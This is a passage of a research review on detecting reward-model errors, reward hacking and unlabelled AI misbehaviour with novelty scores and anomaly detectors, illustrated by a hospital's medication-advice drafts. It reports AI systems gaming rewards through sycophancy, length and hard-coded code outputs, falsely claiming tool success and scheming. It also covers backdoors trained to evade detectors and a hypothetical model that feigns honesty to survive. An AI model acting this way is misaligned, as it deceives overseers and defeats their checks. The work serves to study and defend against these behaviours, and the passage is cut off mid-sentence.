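Reward models can also be prone to errors on answers that a policy seldom produces. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had language models write many answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, then used a reward model to choose the best. As the number of answers grew, the reward model more often replaced a correct choice with an incorrect one.

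For each problem, Li and colleagues took the wrong response with the highest reward and counted how many responses reached the same final answer. For most problems, fewer than five did. Common wrong answers rarely received the highest reward. They suggest that rare answers lie outside the reward model's training distribution, but they didn't measure how far those answers were from it.

Part of the pattern could be chance. Suppose a model writes 32 responses to a problem, and 12 are correct, 8 share one wrong answer, and 12 each give a different wrong answer. If the rewards were random, there would still be a 60% chance that the highest-scoring wrong response gave an answer no other response did. An answer that is rare for this policy can also be common in the preference data if another model wrote the responses there.

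The finding still suggests an easy check. Li and colleagues' own selection method adds up the rewards of all responses that reach the same answer, so one high reward is less likely to get a rare answer selected. Together with other changes, this improved accuracy by up to 5% over other methods that use reward models. The hospital could have its policy write several drafts for each question, then send the case to a pharmacist if the highest-scoring draft gives a different dose from most of the others.

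### Errors between similar responses

Some of the hardest comparisons are between responses that are close together. In Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), *When Distance Distracts*, the distance in question is between the two responses in a preference pair, not between a response and the rest of the preference data. It affects how much the reward model learns from the pair. For the linear head, the size of the training update is

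(1 − p) × ‖e_A − e_B‖,

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct choice. Suppose a model ranks two pairs wrongly by the same amount, with p = 0.27. If the responses are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the updates are 7.3 and 0.37. Even a correctly ranked pair with p = 0.88 and a distance of 10 gives an update of 1.2, more than three times that of the close pair the model got wrong.

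The researchers derive a similar limit on updates to the rest of the network, assuming that it changes smoothly with the embeddings. On a standard benchmark, they find that reasoning pairs have both the smallest distances and the smallest updates. In one example, two pieces of code are nearly identical, but a logical error makes one of them useless.

This could also explain Starling's 58% accuracy on reasoning, since those comparisons came from the same benchmark. The model may have struggled because the right and wrong responses were too similar, even if mathematics and code were not especially far from its preference data. Distance from that data would then explain few of the errors.

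Xie and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each pair's contribution by the distance between its responses, then scaling by a running average of those distances. This raised accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning category by more than 5%, and gains were notable across different base models and training datasets. A hospital whose reward model confuses "3 mg" with "8 mg" may therefore benefit from changing how the model learns from existing labels before collecting new ones.

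Small edits can cause errors too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a comparison if an edit that preserves the meaning reverses its preference. If the edit doesn't change which response is better, at least one of the two rankings must be wrong. Such edits change the medical content little or not at all, but they may change the embedding a lot. In the SCOPE tests, distance scores often flagged reworded questions, so a novelty score might catch some of these reversals while also flagging many rewordings that the reward model handles correctly.

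### Plotting error against distance

The hospital can test whether distance predicts error in its own reward model. It would draw pairs of drafts at random and have pharmacists choose the better draft in each without seeing the rewards. For each pair, it would record how far the drafts are from the preference data and how far they are from each other, then compare the reward model's error rate at different values of each distance.

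With 300 pairs, the pharmacists would need to read 600 drafts, or three weeks' worth. Splitting the pairs into five groups by distance would leave 60 in each. If the true error rates were 20% in the nearest group and 30% in the farthest, the expected numbers of errors would be 12 and 18, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Two groups of 150 would give a clearer answer, though still a rough one.

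The comparison should also allow for the reward gap. If two drafts' rewards differ by only 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the higher-scoring one will win 55% of the time, so frequent errors are expected. Distance is useful if it identifies errors that the gap doesn't predict. For example, among pairs with a gap of about 2, the reward model should be right 88% of the time. If it were right in 87% of the pairs near the preference data but only 70% of those far away, the hospital would have a good reason to send the distant ones to a pharmacist.

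## Whether reward-hacked outputs stand out as outliers

A random sample of drafts shows how often the reward model misjudges ordinary output. But if the hospital trains its policy against the reward model, the policy will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it means that rewards rise while the drafts get worse by the pharmacists' standards. It's an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If hacked drafts look unlike earlier ones, the hospital could use a novelty score to send them to a pharmacist.

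### Outside the data or within it

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why hacked outputs might be unusual. Early in training, higher rewards correspond to real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely covers, where superficial features dominate the score. Suppose the preference data contains drafts with up to five safety warnings, and the reward model has learned to add 0.2 for each warning. A draft with 40 warnings would get 8 points for them, even though patients would not want to read it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes hacking to this kind of extrapolation and proposes keeping the policy's search within the region that the reward model's data supports.

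That remedy doesn't help if the flaw is in the data. Wang and colleagues also describe policies that exploit features such as length and flattery, which tend to correlate with high scores but don't improve the answer. Suppose the drafts in the preference data average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, and people slightly preferred the longer ones. A policy could get more reward for the same advice by raising its average to 200 words. A 200-word draft is only one standard deviation above the data's mean, so no single draft would stand out, even though the average length had risen by a third.

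Some hacks are also hard to see in the output text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes "implicit" reward hacking, in which a model reaches its answer through a shortcut, such as an unintended hint in the training data, but writes plausible reasoning that hides the shortcut.

### InfoRM and its outlier test

The most extensive evidence that hacked outputs are outliers comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, which compresses each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers before the model computes a reward. For each number, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws a random value from that bell curve. For each preference pair, training maximises

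log(probability of the human choice) − β × (cost of preferred response + cost of rejected response),

where the cost of a response is

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response adds no penalty, but it is pure noise. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 before weighting by β. With β = 0.1, using such a number in both responses adds 0.46 to the loss. Raising the probability of the human choice from 60% to 90% lowers the loss by only 0.41, so the model would do better without that number. The bottleneck should therefore discard features that do little to predict preferences.

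The researchers then compared outputs from reinforcement learning with those of the supervised model, which is the same language model after it has learned to imitate example replies but before any reinforcement learning. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the supervised model's outputs in the bottleneck space.
2. Measure each new output's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean, and flag the output if a chi-squared test gives a probability below 0.01. With 128 numbers, the threshold is about 168, compared with an average of 128 for familiar outputs.
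3. Track the share of flagged outputs as training continues.

Miao and colleagues ran these experiments on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to label which outputs were hacked. Across 15 datasets, the hacked outputs had much larger distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the supervised model's outputs. The share of outliers was low early in training, then rose sharply if the policy was learning from a standard reward model. The researchers tracked this share on all 15 datasets for Llama 2, but on only three datasets for the other three models.

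The distance also helped to prevent hacking. The researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the reward, a penalty they show is closely related to the pessimistic use of the last-layer bound. GPT-4 compared answers from a Llama 2 policy trained with this penalty against answers from one trained on InfoRM alone. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking, the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. Stopping training when the share of outliers rose also greatly improved policies trained on a standard reward model.

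### Why the result depends on the reward model

The same test may not work on the hospital's existing reward model. When Miao and colleagues plotted outputs in a standard reward model's latent space (the space of its internal vectors), the points were more scattered and the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's space and apply their outlier measure only there. The hospital would have to train a new reward model with a bottleneck to use the test.

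The AdvPO experiments also found a link between distance and reward error in an ordinary reward model, but they tracked both during training and didn't test whether distance identifies individual hacked outputs.

The choice of distance formula also affects whether hacked outputs stand out. Even in InfoRM's space, Euclidean distance gave hacked and normal outputs heavily overlapping scores, and cosine distance was near zero for almost all outputs. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the two groups. It gives more weight to directions in which the supervised model's outputs hardly vary, which suggests that the hacked outputs differed in those directions. However, the researchers compared the three distances on only one language model and one dataset.

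### What counted as hacking

The main weakness of this evidence is the labels. GPT-4 was instructed to mark a response as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. These faults are easy to see and make a text unusual almost by definition. A fluent draft that recommends the wrong dose has none of them, so GPT-4 would have counted it as normal. The experiments are therefore good evidence that conspicuously bad outputs are outliers in InfoRM's space, but weak evidence about hacked outputs that look ordinary.

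Miao and colleagues had no true reward to check the labels against. They also used GPT-4 to judge which policy gave better answers, so a flaw that GPT-4 misses could go undetected in both measurements.

Before the chi-squared test, they kept only samples within a high-probability region to make the distribution closer to Gaussian. They also remapped the vectors in a way that made hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. Both steps may be reasonable for monitoring a training run, but because of them, the 0.01 threshold doesn't guarantee a 1% false alarm rate on unprocessed outputs.

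The share of outliers would be more useful to the hospital as a warning about the whole policy than as a way to choose drafts for review. If that share jumped from 1% to 10%, the hospital would have good reason to stop training and investigate.

### Hacking that starts close to the data

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels meant to keep the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each policy further against the average score of three small reward models and tested it on school mathematics problems.

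Hacking got worse as the first stage became more conservative. The researchers' measure of cumulative damage rose from 31.1 at the least conservative setting to 43.0 and then 145.8 at the most conservative. Yet the policies that suffered more hacking had produced responses closer to the centre of the reward models' training data. The cosine distance fell from about 0.175 at the least conservative setting to 0.163 at the most conservative. The reward models still disagreed more about the responses of the more conservative policies.

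If this holds up, a low novelty score would not show that an output is free of hacking. But the evidence is weak, because it relies on rank correlations of exactly 1 or −1 across only three settings. Three unrelated numbers will fall into a given order one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 is not credible. The paper is also inconsistent about the conservative policies' responses. Its main text and measurements place them closer to the training data, while a figure caption and the conclusion describe them as out-of-distribution.

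The damage measure is also doubtful. It is based on the relative change in reward minus the relative change in accuracy, so a positive gap indicates hacking. Sahoo and colleagues describe the gap as mostly negative, which means that accuracy grew faster than reward, the opposite of hacking. At the lowest setting, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a tiny constant, so a starting accuracy of zero could explain a number that large.

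The researchers measured the distances after the first stage of training, before the policies began learning from the reward models. At most, the result shows that a policy can start close to the data and still end up hacking, because the hacked outputs could have been far from the data.

### Searching for high-scoring oddities

The hospital could also search for hacks before its policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to write responses that one reward model likes and another strongly dislikes. Its reward is

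R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the second one. A response also has to get a higher R₁ than the average ordinary response to the same prompt. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that scores 1 from both models earns −9. The method treats disagreement between the models as a sign that a response is out-of-distribution, and doesn't measure distance from the training data.

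The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. People compared its responses with ordinary ones, and an attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response people thought was worse. It succeeded 100% of the time against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, and 83% and 79% of the time against two larger models from Nvidia. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's models rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the other rewarded text without punctuation. A novelty score would probably flag all three kinds of response.

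But ordinary training produced less conspicuous hacks. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model for three times the optimal time, only 18% to 24% of its responses counted as successful attacks. In a related test with a simulated true reward, such a policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The hospital's policy might drift similarly, and its drafts would then be harder to pick out than the adversarial ones.

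Disagreement was also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. Its correlation with the simulated true reward was −0.05 for the supervised model's outputs and −0.70 for the adversarial ones. Part of the stronger correlation may come from the search, which favours responses that the second reward model scores very low. Still, the contrast suggests that uncertainty is most useful at the extremes. A pharmacist could learn a lot from a draft with both a high reward and extreme uncertainty, but small differences in uncertainty among ordinary drafts probably mean little.

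The researchers then added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. This required no new human labels. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. But the best policy was only slightly better than before, and the process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

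*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a different search for failures and reports that using only 5% of examples in retraining made a reward model robust to out-of-distribution changes. The researchers don't claim the model is robust to everything, since no search can generate every possible failure.

### Flaws that reward models share

A search based on disagreement will miss a hack that fools both reward models, which is likely if they learned the same bias from the same data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested defences against three such hacks. They measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on coding tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. These were the results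 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Standard reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Beigi and colleagues' Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

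InfoRM and adversarial training both reduced all three hacks, but a lot of hacking remained. The InfoRM results are for the reward model and don't test InfoRM's outlier measure.

The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal vectors. It learns from human-preferred responses and from hacks written by a second policy, which tries to earn high rewards without being detected. The reward model gave 500 genuine and 500 hacked high-reward responses almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. On average, the Auditor put the probability that a response was genuine at 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the hacked ones. The reward model's vectors therefore contained information about hacking that its scores did not reflect.

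But the Auditor learns from examples of hacking, so it isn't a novelty score and may miss new kinds of hacking. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when an Auditor was trained on cheating on code and tested on another kind of hacking, or the reverse.

To find hacks that look ordinary, the hospital could reserve some reviews for a random sample of the highest-reward drafts, whatever their novelty scores. If the pharmacists' ratings of these drafts fall from month to month while the rewards keep rising, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, even if none of its drafts are outliers.

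## Novelty as an alarm for misbehaviour nobody has labelled

Beigi and colleagues trained their Auditor on examples of reward hacking, and it often did little better than chance on a kind of hacking that was missing from those examples. Other classifiers have the same weakness. A novelty score needs no examples of a fault, so it could in principle flag misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

Feng and colleagues trained guard models to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, but kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of 31% across the seven new kinds.

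More varied labels don't reliably close this gap. The researchers trained a small guard model on six of the seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on one of the six kinds, counting a case as caught if at least one of them caught it. The model trained on all six kinds caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the separate models, but only 8% of false claims about tools, compared with 17%. The comparison somewhat favours the separate models, since six models can also raise more false alarms than one.

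A novelty score can catch unlabelled misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour shows up in the representation that the score uses. Suppose the hospital's policy starts to favour one manufacturer's painkillers. The embeddings of its replies will probably shift if it adds a paragraph of praise to every one. But if it just names that brand whenever a patient asks which one to buy, each draft will look like hundreds of earlier ones, so the score is unlikely to flag it.

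Ordinary behaviour also has to be stable enough to model. If the hospital opens a children's clinic in the same week, thousands of legitimate drafts will differ from the reference set too, and the alarm will go off whether or not the policy has changed its brand advice.

### Seven kinds of misbehaviour

Such an alarm is hard to test on existing guard models, because their developers have probably trained them on every well-known failure. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), avoids this by supplying its own restricted training set of about 85,000 labelled conversations. A language model checked samples of the training data for the seven held-out faults. It usually flagged them in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

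The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's hidden states on safe conversations, and separately trained a language model on safe conversations to measure perplexity. They then added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the held-out faults had no influence on the setting. These were the shares caught with the 9-billion-parameter model:

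| Misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
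| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Adding both novelty scores to the guard model raises the average share caught across the seven kinds from 31% to 39%. The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they also include the familiar unsafe conversations. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both scores caught 30% of the new misbehaviour, slightly more than the 28% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

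Mahalanobis distance was usually the more useful of the two novelty scores. Adding it beat adding perplexity on average in five of the six models, although perplexity caught more of the flattery in three. Using both was best in four. MOOD's main results use Mahalanobis distance only with a guard model, so they don't show how well it would do alone.

No combination in the table caught even 10% of the tool deception or the insecure code. The best result for insecure code, 1.8%, is barely above the 1% of safe conversations that the same threshold flags. An instruction-following model that judged conversations against written principles did better on hidden tool use, at 14.7%, but much worse overall. The same approach caught nothing with the other five models, because they sometimes gave safe conversations very low marks and the threshold had to allow for that.

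The benefit of Mahalanobis distance also depends on how many alarms a team can accept. It added 12 percentage points to the published average when the threshold flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, but only 1 point when it flagged 0.5%. The figures in this comparison don't fully match the main results. The hospital's pharmacists can read 1% of drafts, so they would be near the strict end of this range.

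The hospital could easily copy MOOD's method by taking a fault that its pharmacists have already found, such as the outdated dose limit, and removing every example of it from the reference set and from any classifier's training data. The share of drafts with that fault that then reached the top 200 would be a rough guide to how well the alarm would catch a fault nobody has found yet.

### Unusual reasons for ordinary outputs

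The tool deception is hard to catch partly because the text itself can be normal. In one MOOD example, the assistant tells the user that it has added a task to a list, although the function call failed. An honest assistant would write the same sentence after a successful call.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases inside the model, by checking whether the model produced an output for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report its knowledge.

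Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. A robber could swap it for a fake between two frames, and the predicted pictures would stay the same. The proposed method has two steps:

1. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a diamond on the training examples.
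2. For a new prediction of a diamond, test whether the same explanation still applies.

This differs from ordinary novelty detection because a mechanistic anomaly is a strange way of processing an input, even a harmless-looking one. A strange input that the model processes in the normal way doesn't count. For instance, the hospital's policy may usually take a dose from the drug's leaflet. If it instead repeats a dose that the patient suggested, and the patient happens to be right, the draft will look normal but the reason for it will be unusual. The policy could then repeat a wrong dose suggested by another patient.

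The main obstacle is that nobody has an adequate definition of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center was working on one in 2022, and Christiano thought there was a good chance finding explanations for large models would prove impossible. The centre's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the centre's research programme. An unusual reason may also be harmless. Filan (2023) interviewed the centre's Mark Xu about the difficulty of relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour.

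### Experiments with quirky models

Experimenters have replaced explanations with something they can measure, usually distance between hidden states. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. The detector learns only from easy questions with Alice in the prompt. It must then use Mahalanobis distance to tell hard questions with Bob in the prompt from hard questions with Alice.

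A detector could pass this test just by checking for the name Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

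The researchers, two of them at the research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned two language models on each task and tried many detectors. These are the AUROCs for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones, averaged over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
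| Logical relations between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative opinions | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, logic and science tasks, so the detectors' low scores there are understandable, as there was little misbehaviour to detect. But it did learn the faulty rules for populations and opinions, and the average detector still did no better than guessing. The population result needs some caution, because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions were distributed very differently. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* acknowledges that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

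More elaborate detectors didn't help much. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance on hidden states correlated at 0.97 with those for local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a count of newly active sparse features, so all three apparently depended on the same differences. Another approach came closer to measuring reasons by estimating how much the answer would change if the program replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). It sometimes worked modestly where hidden states failed, but it was worse overall, and simply combining the two didn't help.

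Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detector worked just as well in those cases. With Mistral and Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.83 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 when their answers would differ. This fits the theory, since the detector responds to something other than the answer. An expert who reads the flagged outputs will therefore find many correct ones.

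The detectors may also have been responding to the kind of name rather than the faulty reasoning. On modular addition, one of the arithmetic tasks, Mistral's behaviour hardly changed with the name, yet detection was still good, with an average AUROC of 0.88. The high scores on other arithmetic tasks are therefore weaker evidence that distance can reveal unusual reasoning.

The detectors did somewhat better when they could also use the unlabelled test questions. EleutherAI's *mad research update* calls this the offline setting and suggests that it could be easier if a model has only a few abnormal ways of operating. The hospital's weekly list is closer to this setting than an agent that has to decide about each input as it arrives, because the program can compare all 20,000 drafts before it selects any.

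### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, report much stronger results on a different set of problems. Their method, LCF, follows how the hidden state of the prompt's last token changes from layer to layer, somewhat like the TV score for mathematical answers. It learns what is normal from 200 clean examples:

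1. For each layer, subtract the hidden state from the next layer's hidden state to get a vector of changes, δ.
2. Subtract the clean average from each number in δ and divide by its clean standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
3. Put the scores of all layers on a common scale and compute their Mahalanobis distance from the clean average.
4. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold intended to flag 10% of clean prompts.

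The division in step 2 gives most weight to numbers that rarely change, as in ordinary Mahalanobis distance. To set the threshold, the program scores each clean example using layer statistics computed from the other 199.

The largest test used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that a trigger in the prompt activates. Min and colleagues tried seven types of backdoor on two tasks in each of four models. One combination each on Llama 3 and the larger Qwen model was so poor that they left it out of their main averages:

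| Model | Attacks that got through | With the omitted case | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

In the omitted cases, about 77% of attacks got through. The backdoor had also made the model misbehave on clean prompts, so the detector could barely separate them from triggered ones. Omitting these cases makes sense when measuring how well LCF finds a hidden backdoor. But a hospital that bought a model wouldn't know whether its "clean" examples already contained the fault.

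LCF also flagged 62% to 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the type and model. It caught every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material that the model has to process) that switched the model to a different harmless task. It caught as few as 43% of those that added malicious code to a question about code, where code was not unusual. These tests needed clean emails or clean coding questions for calibration, because calibration on general instructions didn't transfer. The hospital would therefore have to calibrate LCF on its own patients' questions.

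Harmful requests can leave a trace in a model's hidden states that distance from normal largely fails to capture. In one control experiment with undisguised harmful requests, LCF separated them from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.65 on Llama 3, while a classifier trained on labelled examples, also using the model's internal behaviour, reached 0.99. The gap almost disappeared on the 14-billion-parameter model, where LCF reached 0.94.

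The most relevant result for the hospital is that LCF failed to predict wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Min and colleagues tested it on three models and got AUROCs of 0.57, 0.58 and 0.48. They had expected this because LCF examines only the prompt, before the model writes anything, and a question that leads to a false answer needn't be unusual. LCF might catch a patient's message that contains hidden instructions, but these results give no reason to expect it to catch the vitamin C reply.

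### Learning from flagged prompts

An alarm saves more work if it has to go off only once for each new kind of misbehaviour. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that learns from the prompts it flags as unfamiliar. The researchers had worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had moved its customer assistant from fixed menus to a language model. In a preliminary test, the widely used guard model LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests in three different ways.

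AdaptiveGuard is a small language model with 137 million parameters that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the centres of the known safe and unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt if it is too far from both. A flagged prompt triggers an update to a small part of the model's weights, which is meant to teach it the new attack without making it forget the old ones.

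The detector caught 95.5% of unfamiliar attack prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, while LlamaGuard, using the same kind of learning, needed four. After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. The F1 score is a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms.

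Yang and colleagues trained their detector to separate familiar from unfamiliar prompts, using some jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input. The high detection rate may therefore depend on new attacks resembling those examples. MOOD's detectors were not trained on any such examples.

The hospital could use the same cycle, with a pharmacist judging the unfamiliar drafts. If the program treated every unfamiliar draft as bad, it would soon learn to block correct advice about new drugs. A classifier trained on the pharmacist's verdicts can learn the fault from the first few examples and check all later drafts for it, even after the fault has become too familiar to raise the novelty score.

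### Misbehaviour that looks ordinary

Novelty scores may be least useful against a capable model that misbehaves on purpose. Such a model would have a reason to keep its outputs ordinary, and it might be better than its reviewers at predicting what ordinary outputs look like. A score based on the text alone could then miss the misbehaviour entirely.

Christiano replies that the internal activity should still differ. He imagines a model that predicts honestly during training because it has concluded that accuracy is the best way to survive, but later deliberately gives a false answer. Both kinds of answer may use the same parts of the model, but the training answers vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while the later answer depends on its strategy. A detector that could distinguish these causes would let developers shut the model down and retrain it on the case the detector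 flagged. He adds that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because people may be unable to supervise the flagged cases adequately.

The quirky models offer some support for this reply, since detection worked even when the faulty rule gave the right answer. But researchers trained those models to follow simple rules with simple triggers, and did not train them to evade detection. Min and colleagues tested a harder case by training three backdoors to escape LCF. At the strongest setting, 76.5% of attacks got through with one backdoor and no more than 16.5% with either of the other two. Johnston and colleagues conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

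It's unclear whether more capable models will make detection easier or harder. LCF worked better on the larger of its two Qwen models in most of the jailbreak and injection tests, and MOOD's detectors generally improved with size. But Johnston and colleagues found that detection was worse on the more capable of their two models. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

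Another problem would remain even with better measurements of internal activity. Suppose the hospital's policy has always worded its advice to please the pharmacists, including in the drafts that make up the reference set. The detector would then have learned that habit as normal, and the alarm wouldn't go off unless the habit changed. A novelty score is more likely to catch misbehaviour that begins after the hospital has collected its reference set.

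## When harmless novelty crowds out familiar errors

Every unusual draft the pharmacists read takes the place of an ordinary one. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many drafts of each kind there are, how often each kind is wrong, and how well the detector separates them.

### What 100 reviews find

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 drafts in a week when the only pharmacist on duty can read just 100. Of these, 200 are novel and 20% of them are wrong, which makes 40 errors. The other 9,800 are familiar and only 3% of them are wrong, but that makes 294 errors. The overall error rate is 3.34%.

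With a perfect novelty detector, the pharmacist would read 100 novel drafts and find about 20 errors, compared with about 3 in a random 100. But she would see none of the 294 errors in familiar drafts. If only 2% of the novel drafts were wrong, she would find about 2 errors, fewer than the 3 expected in a random 100.

Even 20 errors a week hardly changes what patients receive. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

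overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed).

Here the pharmacist catches 6% of the errors by reading 1% of the drafts, so the error rate among the rest falls from 3.34% to 3.17%. If all 100 drafts she read were wrong, the rate would still be 2.36%. Because she reads so few drafts, most of the benefit has to come from how the hospital uses her verdicts. If 150 of the familiar errors repeat the same outdated dose limit, finding one and correcting the policy would prevent more errors than seven weeks of perfect novelty selection would catch.

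### When novel drafts are rare

Real detectors miss some novel drafts and flag some familiar ones. Suppose this one flags 80% of the novel drafts and 5% of the familiar ones. It then flags 160 novel and 490 familiar drafts, so only about a quarter of the 650 flagged drafts are novel. If flagged drafts contain errors as often as novel or familiar drafts in general, about 47 of the 650 (7.2%) contain errors. The pharmacist would find about 7 errors in 100 flagged drafts, twice as many as in a random 100 but about a third as many as with the perfect detector.

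Familiar drafts dominate the flags because 5% of a large group can outnumber 80% of a small one. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the extra work it causes, since an analyst has to examine every false alarm. The problem gets worse as novel drafts get rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 drafts were novel, the same detector would flag 515, of which 3% would be novel. The error rate among the flagged drafts would be 3.5%, barely above the overall rate of 3.0%.

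Reading the 100 highest-scoring outputs might work better or worse than reading 100 flagged outputs chosen at random. In one of the SCOPE tests, the very highest scores all belonged to familiar newsgroup posts.

### The break-even condition

Selecting by novelty finds more errors than random selection only if the error rate among the reviewed drafts is higher than the overall rate. Let π be the novel share of all drafts, q the novel share of the reviewed ones, and e_N and e_F the error rates of novel and familiar drafts. With B reviews, and again assuming that flags don't depend on errors within each group, the number of extra errors found is

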